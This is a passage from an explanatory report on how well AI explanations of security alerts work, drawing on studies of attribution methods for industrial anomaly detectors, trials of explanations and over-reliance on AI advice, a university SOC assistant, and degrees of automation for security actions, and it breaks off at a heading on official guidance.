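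The setup may explain much of that result. The model had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It often lacked the information to judge an alert, so analysts who wanted a verdict had little reason to ask it for one.

An analyst can also over-rely on a model without asking it for a verdict. When explaining commands, GPT-4 often inferred their purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. If the model wrongly describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst who believes it will probably close the alert, and the log will show only a request for an explanation. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct or improved decisions.

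The logs contain a few signs of the opposite error. Among 13 analysts who stopped using the model within two months, one quit using it after two wrong answers in a row and another after it refused a request. Nine showed no frustration, so they may have had no further use for it. Two other analysts kept using the model for months despite apparent errors. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries.

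According to *AI cybersecurity study*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, the next phase of the research will cover two years of data and include analysts' own accounts of their experience. Newer tools may produce a different pattern. GPT-4 answered only when an analyst asked a question, whereas an agent like Microsoft's attaches a verdict to every email before anyone opens it. Analysts who would rather see the evidence first must then deliberately avoid looking at the verdict.

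## What can an explanation of an alert show, and is it accurate?

In Bono's phishing trial, each verdict came with a short written reason, which is one kind of explanation. Each kind answers a different question, as the table shows for a chlorine alert at the water utility.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that fired | Which condition did the event meet? | Chlorine above the limit for five minutes | Why chlorine rose |
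| Confidence score | How likely is an attack, according to the model? | 0.9 | What the estimate rests on |
| Attribution | Which inputs contributed most to the model's output? | Analyser first, dosing pump second | Whether an input is a cause or a symptom |
| Counterfactual | What change would have removed the alert? | A chlorine reading 0.4 milligrams per litre lower | Which of several possible changes matters |
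| Similar past cases | What happened when the plant last looked like this? | Two earlier alerts during filter cleaning | Whatever is new this time |
| Written reasons | What account fits the evidence? | A contractor's account raised the dose at an odd hour | Which parts the language model invented |
| Raw evidence | What did the logs and instruments record? | The command, the login and the readings | What the records mean, and whether someone forged them |

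An explanation is probably easiest to check when it names a broken control rule. *SRLR* (2025) describes software that recovers a plant's control rules from its data. In one test attack, an actuator should have been on according to the rules, but the attacker had switched it off. An operator can check that finding against the control logic. But some sensors neither drive a controller nor have readings that change with any actuator, so no such rule applies to them.

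Past cases help only when there are some, and many of the alerts in *SherAgent*'s sample had no precedent.

### From sensor readings to a ranked list

Attribution is the kind of explanation that researchers have tested most thoroughly on industrial systems. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used neural-network detectors that work in four steps:

1. The detector takes the last 50 readings from every sensor and actuator.
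2. It predicts the next reading of each one, using patterns learned from normal operation.
3. It compares each prediction with the actual reading and squares the difference, which gives every component an error.
4. It averages the errors and raises an alert if the average is above a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold so that only 0.05% of readings in normal operation would exceed it. At one reading a second, that is still about 43 readings a day.

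The average error shows that something in the plant is unusual, but not which component. Attribution methods score and rank the components. The simplest ranks them by their errors. Others examine how the detector responds to its inputs. SHAP and LEMNA make many small changes to the inputs, record how the output changes, and fit a simpler model that provides the scores. A saliency map uses the detector's internal mathematics to calculate how strongly the average error depends on each input. Counterfactual methods replace one component's readings with normal ones and measure how much the error falls.

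### An example with three sensors

Suppose a treatment plant normally handles 100 litres of water a second. Its controller adds chlorine in proportion to the flow, aiming for 2 milligrams per litre. An intruder forges the flow meter's reading to show 125 litres a second. The controller raises the dosing rate from 200 to 250 milligrams a second, but the real flow is still 100 litres a second, so the water contains 2.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre.

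The detector has learned that chlorine equals the dosing rate divided by the flow. From the readings it receives, it predicts a chlorine level of 250 ÷ 125 = 2. Each error in the table is the difference between the predicted and received readings, divided by the sensor's typical error and then squared. All the figures are invented.

| Sensor | Predicted | Reading | Typical error | Squared error |
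|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow meter (forged) | 123 | 125 | 2 | 1 |
| Dosing rate | 246 | 250 | 2 | 4 |
| Chlorine analyser | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 25 |

The average error is 10, so the detector raises an alert if the threshold is 6. Ranking the sensors by error puts the downstream chlorine analyser first, even though it is working perfectly, and the forged flow meter last. The flow meter's error is small because the detector predicts its next reading from recent ones, which the intruder also forged.

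A counterfactual method can do better by testing which input produced the wrong chlorine prediction. It replaces one input at a time with its usual value and scores that input by how much the analyser's error falls. Replacing the forged flow reading with the usual flow of 100 changes the prediction to 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5 and reduces the error from 25 to 0, so the flow meter scores 25. Replacing the dosing rate of 250 with the usual 200 changes the prediction to 1.6 and raises the error to 81, so the dosing rate scores −56. The analyser's own past readings are not used in this prediction and score 0. The flow meter now correctly ranks first.

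But the same three readings would appear if demand really had risen to 125 litres a second, the controller had responded properly, and the intruder had forged the analyser's reading instead. The method would then wrongly identify the flow meter's reading as the false one. A flow meter that had drifted by itself would also produce these readings. No calculation from the three numbers can tell these cases apart. A hand-tested water sample would at least show whether the flow meter or the analyser was wrong.

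### How often attribution finds the right component

Fung, Zeng and Bauer tested attribution on 156 manipulations of single components. Sixty-seven came from attacks staff had carried out on two working water testbeds in Singapore, SWaT (water treatment) and WADI (water distribution). The other 89 came from a simulated chemical plant, in which the researchers altered one sensor or actuator at a time by two to five standard deviations.

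The researchers used five detectors. AR and PASAD are statistical methods that model each component separately, and the other three are neural networks. The researchers compared ranking components by error with eight other attribution methods. The table shows the manipulated component's rank by error at the moment of the alert.

| Detector | Manipulations detected, of 156 | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
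|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| CNN (neural network) | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU (neural network) | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM (neural network) | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Earlier researchers located eight of ten attacks with a few top-ranked components, but ten attacks were too few to show how well the method works in general. The percentages in the table leave out undetected manipulations. If these count as failures, the CNN's top-ranked component was right in 40 of 156 cases, or 26%.

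Some attacks may also have been detected by chance. An attack counted as detected if any reading during it crossed the threshold. For AR and PASAD, the researchers set the threshold so that one normal reading in 200 would cross it. At one reading a second, four or five readings would cross it by chance during a fifteen-minute attack, which may partly explain why these two detectors so often pointed to the wrong component.

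At the moment of the alert, more sophisticated methods did no better than ranking components by error. Ranking by error placed the manipulated component in the top 14% to 19% of the list on average, depending on the neural network. The best of the other eight methods, saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA, placed it in the top 19% to 26%.

### Why timing and the type of attack matter

In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised a chemical sensor's reading, which shut down part of the plant. The sensor's prediction error was too small to trigger an alert. The detector raised an alert more than 100 seconds later, when many other components had departed from their predicted values. Alerts can also come too early, when most of the 50 readings still come from normal operation.

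When the researchers used a window that began exactly when the attack did, LEMNA's average placement improved from about the top 24% to between the top 8% and 11%. Nobody knows the start time during a real attack, but investigators can try different windows afterwards using stored readings. LEMNA was about as accurate on attacks the detectors had missed, so it could also help staff investigate incidents they discover some other way.

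Even with this ideal timing, accuracy depended on what the attacker did. LEMNA ranked manipulated sensors in about the top 8%. It ranked manipulated actuators with only a few settings, such as a valve that is open or shut, between the top 25% and 29%. Manipulations were also harder to locate when they were small or affected several components at once.

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses by moving a sensor's reading to its false value gradually instead of all at once. In five simulated cases, the CNN took 1,232 seconds on average to detect the gradual change, compared with 200 seconds for a sudden one. LEMNA's average placement of the manipulated sensor fell from the top 12% to 55% of the way down the list, which is no better than chance.

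Averaging the scores from LEMNA, saliency maps and ranking by error worked better than any single method. The averaged scores were most accurate 25 to 50 seconds after the alert, so an operator who can wait that long may get a more accurate explanation.

### Later attempts to find the cause

Many attribution methods test the detector on impossible combinations of readings. In the three-sensor example, a flow of 100 would never normally occur with a dosing rate of 250, because the controller ties them together. A neural network may respond unpredictably to combinations absent from its training data. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by taking replacement readings from normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly.

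On SWaT, which has 51 sensors and actuators, Mishra and colleagues' best version ranked 54% of the manipulated components in its top three, averaged across attacks, compared with 39% for the best earlier method. A common form of SHAP ranked 5.5% in its top three, slightly worse than choosing three components at random. The new method found none of the manipulated components in 14 of 36 attacks. Mishra and colleagues did not compare it with ranking by error, the simple method that did best at the moment of the alert in 2024, so it is hard to say how much the field has improved.

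Other researchers have tried to account for the connections between components. In *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) score pairs of components as well as single ones. They report results about 20% better on average than SHAP and LEMNA when an attacker manipulates several components. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) uses a network of dependencies, but its links have no direction, so someone who knows the control logic must still work out which component affected which. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) warns that hidden common causes remain a problem even when researchers combine methods. For instance, a third component may make two pumps change together even though neither pump affects the other.

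### Was it an attack?

Even if an attribution names the right component, the operator still needs to know why it is behaving oddly. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) studied this question in a simulation of four oil wells. A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a plant and calculates what its instruments should read. The twin in this study used physical relationships, such as that the flow into a shared pipe should equal the flow out of it.

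The system detected every ordinary attack, in a median of 1.7 hours. It labelled only 42% of them as attacks when it raised the alert, and 73% six hours later. Early in an attack, the readings looked much like those from a faulty instrument. Some single-sensor faults and attacks were almost identical by design, so no method could have separated them all. When the attacker knew the twin's equations and kept the readings consistent with them, the system detected 45% of attacks and almost never identified the cause.

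Its confidence scores were fairly accurate, differing from the observed frequencies by 2 to 6 percentage points on average. But acting on the most probable cause was not always sensible. When the researchers gave all four possibilities (normal operation, fault, weather and attack) equal weight, acting on the most probable one cost about twice as much as sending every alert to the security team, because it treated 58% of attacks as faults or weather. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it cost slightly less than sending everything. The costs are illustrative, but they show why a label such as "probable fault" should come with the remaining probability of an attack.

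*System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a digital twin with a language model, GPT-5-mini. The twin learns how each sensor normally behaves under each combination of actuator settings. When the readings break these patterns, the language model explains the mismatch and suggests what to inspect. In unclear cases, it also decides whether the readings are abnormal.

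In the example Woo and colleagues published, an attacker forced a valve open until a tank overflowed. The language model named that valve and a pump as the main suspects. It was right about the valve, but the attack description does not mention any tampering with the pump. They measured how often the system detects attacks, but not how often its explanations are correct.

*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports on 2024 work in which University of Bristol researchers paired two detectors with four explanation methods. Together, the detectors flagged all but one of SWaT's 41 attacks. The article gives no accuracy figure for the explanations. The university described a score under development for the explanations' "perceived correctness and confidence", but an operator can think an explanation is correct when it names the wrong pump.

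### Faithful, correct and useful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's output, correct if it identifies what happened in the plant, and useful if it helps the reader decide what to do next. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. In the second version of the three-sensor example, the attribution was faithful, because changing the flow reading would have removed the analyser's error, but it was incorrect, because the intruder had forged the analyser's reading.

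Fung and colleagues found a similar difference. In a controlled test, they altered one input while all the others matched the detector's predictions, so the altered input was the only source of error. For the CNN on SWaT, SHAP and saliency maps ranked that input between second and third on average, while ranking by prediction error placed it about sixteenth. At the moment of a real alert, ranking by error did better than SHAP and saliency maps. A method that traces a detector's calculation well can therefore still be poor at locating an attack, because a real attack also disturbs the rest of the plant.

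An explanation can also be useful without naming the right component. In the first version of the example, ranking by error pointed to the chlorine analyser, but an operator who sent someone to check it with a water sample would discover the dangerous dose. How accurate an explanation needs to be depends on what the operator will do with it.

Fung and colleagues' survey of seven practitioners gives some idea of how many omissions they would accept. On a five-point scale, they rated a hypothetical list of ten components 4.3 if it omitted the manipulated component 5% of the time, but 1.6 if it did so 40% of the time. The neural networks' actual top-ten lists omitted it 28% to 34% of the time. The survey did not test whether such lists improve decisions.

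### Why a fluent reason may have none of these properties

A language model that explains a detector's alert has no access to the detector's calculation unless the designers supply it. It can still write a convincing explanation from the readings alone. In the first version of the three-sensor example, it might write: "The dosing pump is delivering too much chlorine, probably because of a mechanical fault. Inspect the pump."

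An explanation that blamed the pump would be unfaithful, because the alert came mainly from a mismatch between the chlorine reading and the level implied by the flow and dosing readings. It would also be incorrect, because the pump is delivering what the controller ordered. And it would be of little use, because a technician who inspected the pump would find nothing wrong while the overdose continued. In Bono's seeded errors, too, the verdicts were wrong but the reasons were plausible.

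Woo and colleagues give the language model the broken patterns and actuator settings instead of raw sensor data, because they say raw data could lead it to invent things. This should make its reasons more faithful, but it cannot correct a mistake in the evidence. A language model that turned the CNN's top-ranked component into a confident sentence would name the wrong component in 61% of detected cases. A better explanation would show the other candidates and link each statement to a reading or log entry, so that the operator could check it against the plant.

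## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

An accurate explanation may not improve a decision, because the operator may ignore it, misread it or treat it as a reason to stop checking. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues argue that people should rely on correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. By that standard, an explanation helps if it leads operators to do both more often.

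### Why accuracy and trust can mislead

Explanations can raise overall accuracy even when they lead analysts to reject fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, analysts accept 80% of the right verdicts and reject 50% of the wrong ones, so they make 72 + 5 = 77 correct decisions. Explanations make them more willing to agree, so they accept 90% of the right verdicts but reject only 40% of the wrong ones, which gives 81 + 4 = 85 correct decisions.

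With explanations, the analysts are more accurate overall because they reject nine fewer correct verdicts, but they also accept one more wrong one. If accepting a wrong verdict does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanations have made the SOC worse off. That could easily be the case when the wrong verdict means a missed attack.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Splitting the advice by type of data, instead of giving one combined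 verdict, made people less likely to override wrong advice. Showing analysts separate verdicts on network traffic and process readings may therefore not make them more critical.

Reported trust is a weak measure of whether explanations improve decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. Explainability would then account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which cannot show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong.

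### Experiments outside security

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but the explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI. In the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised and would have done better alone.

In studies with 1,626 people, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had most influenced the answer.

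On beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlighting reached 88%. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than showing the AI's answer and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

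The book review task was a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on that task easy to spot, so they may have learned early to trust it less.

Some participants used the highlighting as a shortcut. In a sample of participants' descriptions, 29 said it helped them read faster and 17 said they used explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues point out that a reader could stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss a negative ending. An operator who looks only at the top-ranked sensor could make a similar mistake.

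The study also gave people reasons for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. With these reasons, people agreed less often with low-confidence advice, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have doubted the AI without knowing the right answer themselves.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that such results arise because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will just accept the answer.

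In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, but on harder mazes, people given explanations accepted fewer of them. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to understand or when a correct answer earned them more money.

The same reasoning applies to a SOC. If 5% of an AI's verdicts are wrong, an analyst who checks every verdict will find about one mistake in every 20 checks. Finding each mistake takes nearly seven hours if a check takes 20 minutes, but only 40 minutes if a check takes two. Few analysts will keep up the slower checking, whatever their instructions. A maze is an unusually favourable test, though, because anyone can see whether a route reaches the exit, while an operator may have to wait for a water sample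 before knowing whether an explanation is correct.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested another approach, cognitive forcing, in which the software makes people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first or making them wait. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did. It most helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

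Vasconcelos and colleagues note that cognitive forcing also made people accept correct advice less often. They add that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses the tool its analysts prefer could therefore end up with worse decisions.

### What newer reviews add

The reviews from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm these findings, although they suggest that explanations have a small average benefit instead of none. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help. They did only slightly better than people given AI advice alone, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still. Haag found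 no significant difference between explanations based on attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They conclude that explanations may make an AI system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Complex explanations can overload people, and very simple ones can mislead them. In one of the studies, of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, overly simple explanations were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong.

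Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to check. In another study they review, people choosing between job candidates checked less when a dashboard showed one overall score than when it showed several separate scores, though decision quality did not differ significantly. A single anomaly score may also discourage analysts from looking further.

Most of this research was done in conditions very different from those in a SOC. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) find in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions.

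### Four ways to explain a security alert

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested explanations of simulated security alerts on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 alerts, four for each style of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

The confidence display used bars and colours to show the AI's estimate of how likely a threat was. The written reasons were two or three sentences long. The counterfactual display showed which details would have changed the AI's decision, and sometimes let participants adjust them. The hybrid display showed confidence first and gave written reasons on request.

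| Display | Correct judgements | Average time per alert | Self-rated workload, out of 100 | "Trust calibration", out of 100 | Changed judgement after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

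Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the hybrid and counterfactual displays, but they found the counterfactuals more tiring. Some novices accepted the written reasons uncritically.

Each accuracy figure in the study comes from only 96 judgements, so the hybrid's 17-point lead over the confidence display amounts to about 17 more correct answers. A rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent puts the true difference between about 5 and 29 points. Rajhans varied the order of the styles but does not say whether the alerts rotated between them. If they did not, one style may have had easier alerts.

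The security study also had no group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI predictions made people more accurate and that explanations had no significant further effect. Without a group that saw only the predictions, the researchers could have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement. The confidence display is the closest thing to a baseline in the security study, but nobody knows whether it was better or worse than showing the verdict alone.

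Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong, or how accurate people were when it was. If the AI was usually right, the hybrid may have done well by persuading people to agree with the AI. The changes of judgement do not show whether this happened. Rajhans calls the hybrid's 23% "justified", but the definition counts every change, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so it measures how much people trusted the AI, not whether they trusted it at the right times. Someone who trusted a useless tool completely would get a high score. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the design advice as preliminary and calls for larger studies in real SOCs.

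### An AI assistant in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of an AI assistant on real alerts. During the 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as first-tier analysts in a large university's SOC and built a language-model agent, the Companion, to take over repetitive searches and report writing.

An analyst gave the Companion a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. The Companion checked outside addresses in threat databases, searched the logs for the internal machine involved and tried to identify its owner. It then drafted a report with its evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them, and the analyst still decided how to close the ticket.

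For the last four months, other experienced analysts could use the Companion if they wished. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

Analysts reused some or all of the Companion's text in 91% of tickets. They kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Many analysts therefore accepted the evidence it had gathered but made their own decisions. In 34 tickets, they replaced its proposed action with no action.

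The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct how the verdicts changed:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In the study by Banstola and colleagues, analysts accepted every benign verdict, and 34 of their 36 changes made the verdict less serious. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts often missed attacks when the AI labelled them harmless. Over-reliance on benign verdicts is therefore the greater worry, although Banstola and colleagues say analysts' willingness to change verdicts eases the concern about over-reliance.

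All 38 benign verdicts may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently checked them, so the study shows what analysts adopted, not whether they made better decisions. The researchers had also built the tool they were evaluating.

### Why screenshots seemed to matter

At first, the Companion reported its search results only as text. Analysts were unwilling to accept even correct results, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. From 28 May, the Companion also saved a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts included all the screenshots in 78 of the next 105 reports and some in another 17.

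A screenshot makes checking easier. The language model could invent a sentence about what a threat database contained, but it produced only text, so it could not fake an image of the page. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also observed people looking for sources to verify a language model's answers and treating contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

The Companion also saved the university's analysts from having to take the screenshots they already attached to their own reports. Some of its popularity may reflect less paperwork rather than greater confidence in its evidence.

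A genuine screenshot can also support a wrong conclusion. One alert concerned a connection to a harmless website that displays a computer's public IP address. As background, the alert linked to a malware sample known to use such sites. The Companion looked up the sample and described it as though it were on the university's machine. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine, and the sample was malicious, but nothing connected the sample to the machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

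The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that screenshots increased reuse. The median similarity between the draft and the filed report rose from 50% to about 97%, and a score near 50% is typical when an analyst writes the report from scratch. But only three tickets predate the screenshots, so the 50% median is the score of a single ticket. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and they had had more time to get used to it by the time screenshots were added.

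Letting analysts write their own instructions for the Companion, including how to lay out a report, probably mattered too. The median similarity was 98% on the 55 tickets that used these instructions and 70% on the 38 that used the original ones. At least 35 of those 38 tickets also had screenshots, so screenshots alone cannot explain the rise to 97%.

Use of the Companion grew from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four weeks tracked. The researchers estimate that it saved its main users 30% to 50% of their time, but that figure depends on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. One of the three main users took a median of 21 minutes per ticket with the Companion. That analyst had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and that a complex one took between 20 and 30.

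### When analysts delete the doubt

In 26 tickets, analysts removed the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. This may have been reasonable. Fifteen of these tickets concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a machine inside a network from outside. Students at the university often run their own devices, so the analysts knew that such tunnels were common there. The Companion lacked that base rate and treated each tunnel as suspicious.

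But attackers use the same service, and a malicious tunnel could produce the same alert. Once the analyst deletes the doubt, a supervisor cannot tell whether the analyst ruled out an attack or assumed there wasn't one.

A better explanation would keep the uncertainty and add the reason for closing the ticket, such as "the logs are inconclusive, but students often run tunnels". The reason would also show where the judgement stops applying. At a water utility, for example, a tunnel from an engineering workstation would need an urgent explanation.

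The researchers found one invented detail in the 108 tickets, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from. Analysts rarely asked such questions, and sent the Companion follow-up messages in only 17 tickets. This single example is weak evidence of how often analysts would catch such errors.

### Evidence from industrial systems

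The university study is most relevant to infrastructure companies' office networks, where analysts use similar databases and logs. Screenshots may be weaker evidence in a plant, because an assistant could take a genuine screenshot of a false reading. Intruders have manipulated operators' displays at US water and energy facilities.

In *Security in Process*, Lohfink, Duque Anton and colleagues (2019) ran an early test on data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. Their display draws each sensor's readings as a spiral, with one turn per process cycle. Colour represents the reading, and the line thickens as the anomaly score rises. When the process runs normally, similar colours line up from one turn to the next, so people can see a break in the pattern.

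Fifteen people without cybersecurity experience, 11 of them with a technical background, tried the display. When asked to assess particular alerts, 93% recognised a real attack and 85% recognised a false positive. Many studies of explanations do not report separately how often people accept correct alerts and how often they reject wrong ones.

All the participants also found an attack for which the researchers had deleted the detector's alert, but the researchers had told them which period to examine. In a control room, nobody would know where to look for an attack that the detector had missed. The researchers had also artificially added the false positive to the data, so it was probably easier to dismiss than an alert caused by maintenance or a worn valve.

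Lohfink and colleagues did not compare the spirals with another display in this test, so the results do not show that the spirals improved decisions. One security expert who tried the system liked it and thought it could also help with ordinary process monitoring. The researchers expected trained plant staff to do better than the 15 participants but did not test any.

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners about explanations, but the practitioners only rated hypothetical lists of components. Neither study measured how control-room operators decide with and without an explanation. Researchers could measure this in a simulator by giving operators comparable alerts, some with explanations and some without. The alerts should include faults, attacks and wrong AI verdicts in both directions, and checking an alert should take as long as it does in a real plant.

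Without results like these, it is uncertain how well findings from studies using mazes, reviews and office alerts apply to a physical process. CISA and its partner agencies also doubt that explanation tools are enough for OT.

### Which designs have support

The best-supported approach is to let operators quickly check the AI's verdict against evidence the AI did not write. In the chlorine case, the alert could link each statement to the original command, the login record and a reading from a separate analyser. The maze experiments support this approach most directly, and the university study suggests analysts will use such evidence. The value of the evidence depends on whether its sources are independent and relevant, as the malware example shows.

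Experiments suggest that asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance. It also leads people to reject good advice, so it makes most sense where accepting a wrong verdict would do much more harm than rejecting a right one. A utility might require it before an analyst closes an alert about a dosing controller, but not for every suspicious email.

A confidence score is a reasonable starting point, since the explanations Bansal and colleagues tested did no better. But people can use the score sensibly only if it is calibrated. The hybrid display is promising, but the evidence for it comes from one small study. The case for written reasons alone is weaker because they can persuade people without helping them find mistakes, though they could still guide people to the evidence.

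*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. An infrastructure company could do this with past alerts whose causes it knows. It would show some analysts the AI's verdict alone and others the verdict with an explanation, include some wrong verdicts, and count the correct verdicts each group accepts and the wrong ones it rejects.

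## Which actions should wait for a person, and how is that oversight tested?

An explanation can prevent a mistake only if someone reads it before the software acts. Infrastructure companies therefore have to decide which security actions need a person's approval, and then test whether the people approving them notice errors.

### Degrees of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes a ten-point scale from no computer help to software that decides everything and ignores people. The table condenses the scale to five arrangements, using the contractor's remote session at the water utility as the example.

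| Arrangement | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests closing the session | The session stays open |
| Approval (human in the loop) | Prepares to close it and waits for a yes | The session stays open |
| Veto (human on the loop) | Announces that it will close the session in two minutes | The session closes |
| Action with notice | Closes it, then tells the analyst | It stays closed until someone reopens it |
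| Full autonomy | Closes it and may tell nobody | It stays closed, perhaps without anyone knowing why |

Approval and veto differ most when a message may go unread, such as at two in the morning. If nobody reads it, a system that must wait for approval leaves an intruder connected, while one that acts unless a person vetoes it can cut off a contractor in the middle of an urgent repair.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also separated four jobs that software can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that reliable software can do much of the gathering and analysis, but that people should keep more of the choice where a mistake could cause serious harm. These jobs are harder to separate in a SOC, because software that filters out an alert both analyses information and chooses to do nothing about a possible attack.

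### Sorting security actions

How much freedom to give the software depends mainly on whether staff can undo the action, what it could do to the physical process, how much time there is, and what harm a delay would cause. The last column of the table is a starting point that a company would adjust to its own plant.

| Action | Undoing it | Physical consequence | Time available | Cost of delay | Reasonable default |
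|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Easy, but people rarely look again | None directly | Usually hours | A longer queue | Software closes routine office alerts and people check a sample; a person closes alerts about controllers |
| Blocking an outside address | Seconds | Usually none, unless a remote site or vendor uses it | Seconds to minutes | The intruder may get further in | Software acts, tells the SOC and lets the block expire |
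| Disabling an account | Minutes | Serious if it locks out an operator | Minutes | The intruder keeps using the account | Software acts on office accounts; control-room accounts need approval |
| Isolating a controller | Minutes for the connection, longer for the process | Operators may lose sight or control of equipment | Depends on the process | More malicious commands may arrive | The operator approves |
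| Stopping a process | Hours or days | The shutdown may itself be hazardous | Depends on the process | Possibly injury or damage | The operator decides; existing safety systems still act by themselves |

Closing an alert can be the hardest action in the table to correct, even though it looks like the mildest, because nobody complains about an attack that the software has dismissed. An analyst who loses access to a website, by contrast, will complain within minutes.

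Requiring approval should also save more money than it loses. In the invented plant described earlier, a needless shutdown costs $2 million and a justified one averts a $20 million loss. Suppose that, over many such plants and years, software proposes 100 shutdowns, 20 of them justified. An approver who stops half of the 80 needless ones saves $80 million. Wrongly refusing one justified shutdown costs $20 million, which reduces the saving to $60 million. Approval also delays the other 19 justified shutdowns, so it is worthwhile if each delay costs less than about $3.2 million, or 16% of the loss that a prompt shutdown would avert.

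An approver who stops only eight of the 80 needless shutdowns saves $16 million but loses $20 million through the wrong refusal. The company would do better without approval, even if waiting cost nothing. The case for approval would be stronger if the shutdowns were hazardous, but the result would still depend on how many wrong proposals the approver catches, which few companies measure.

### What official guidance recommends

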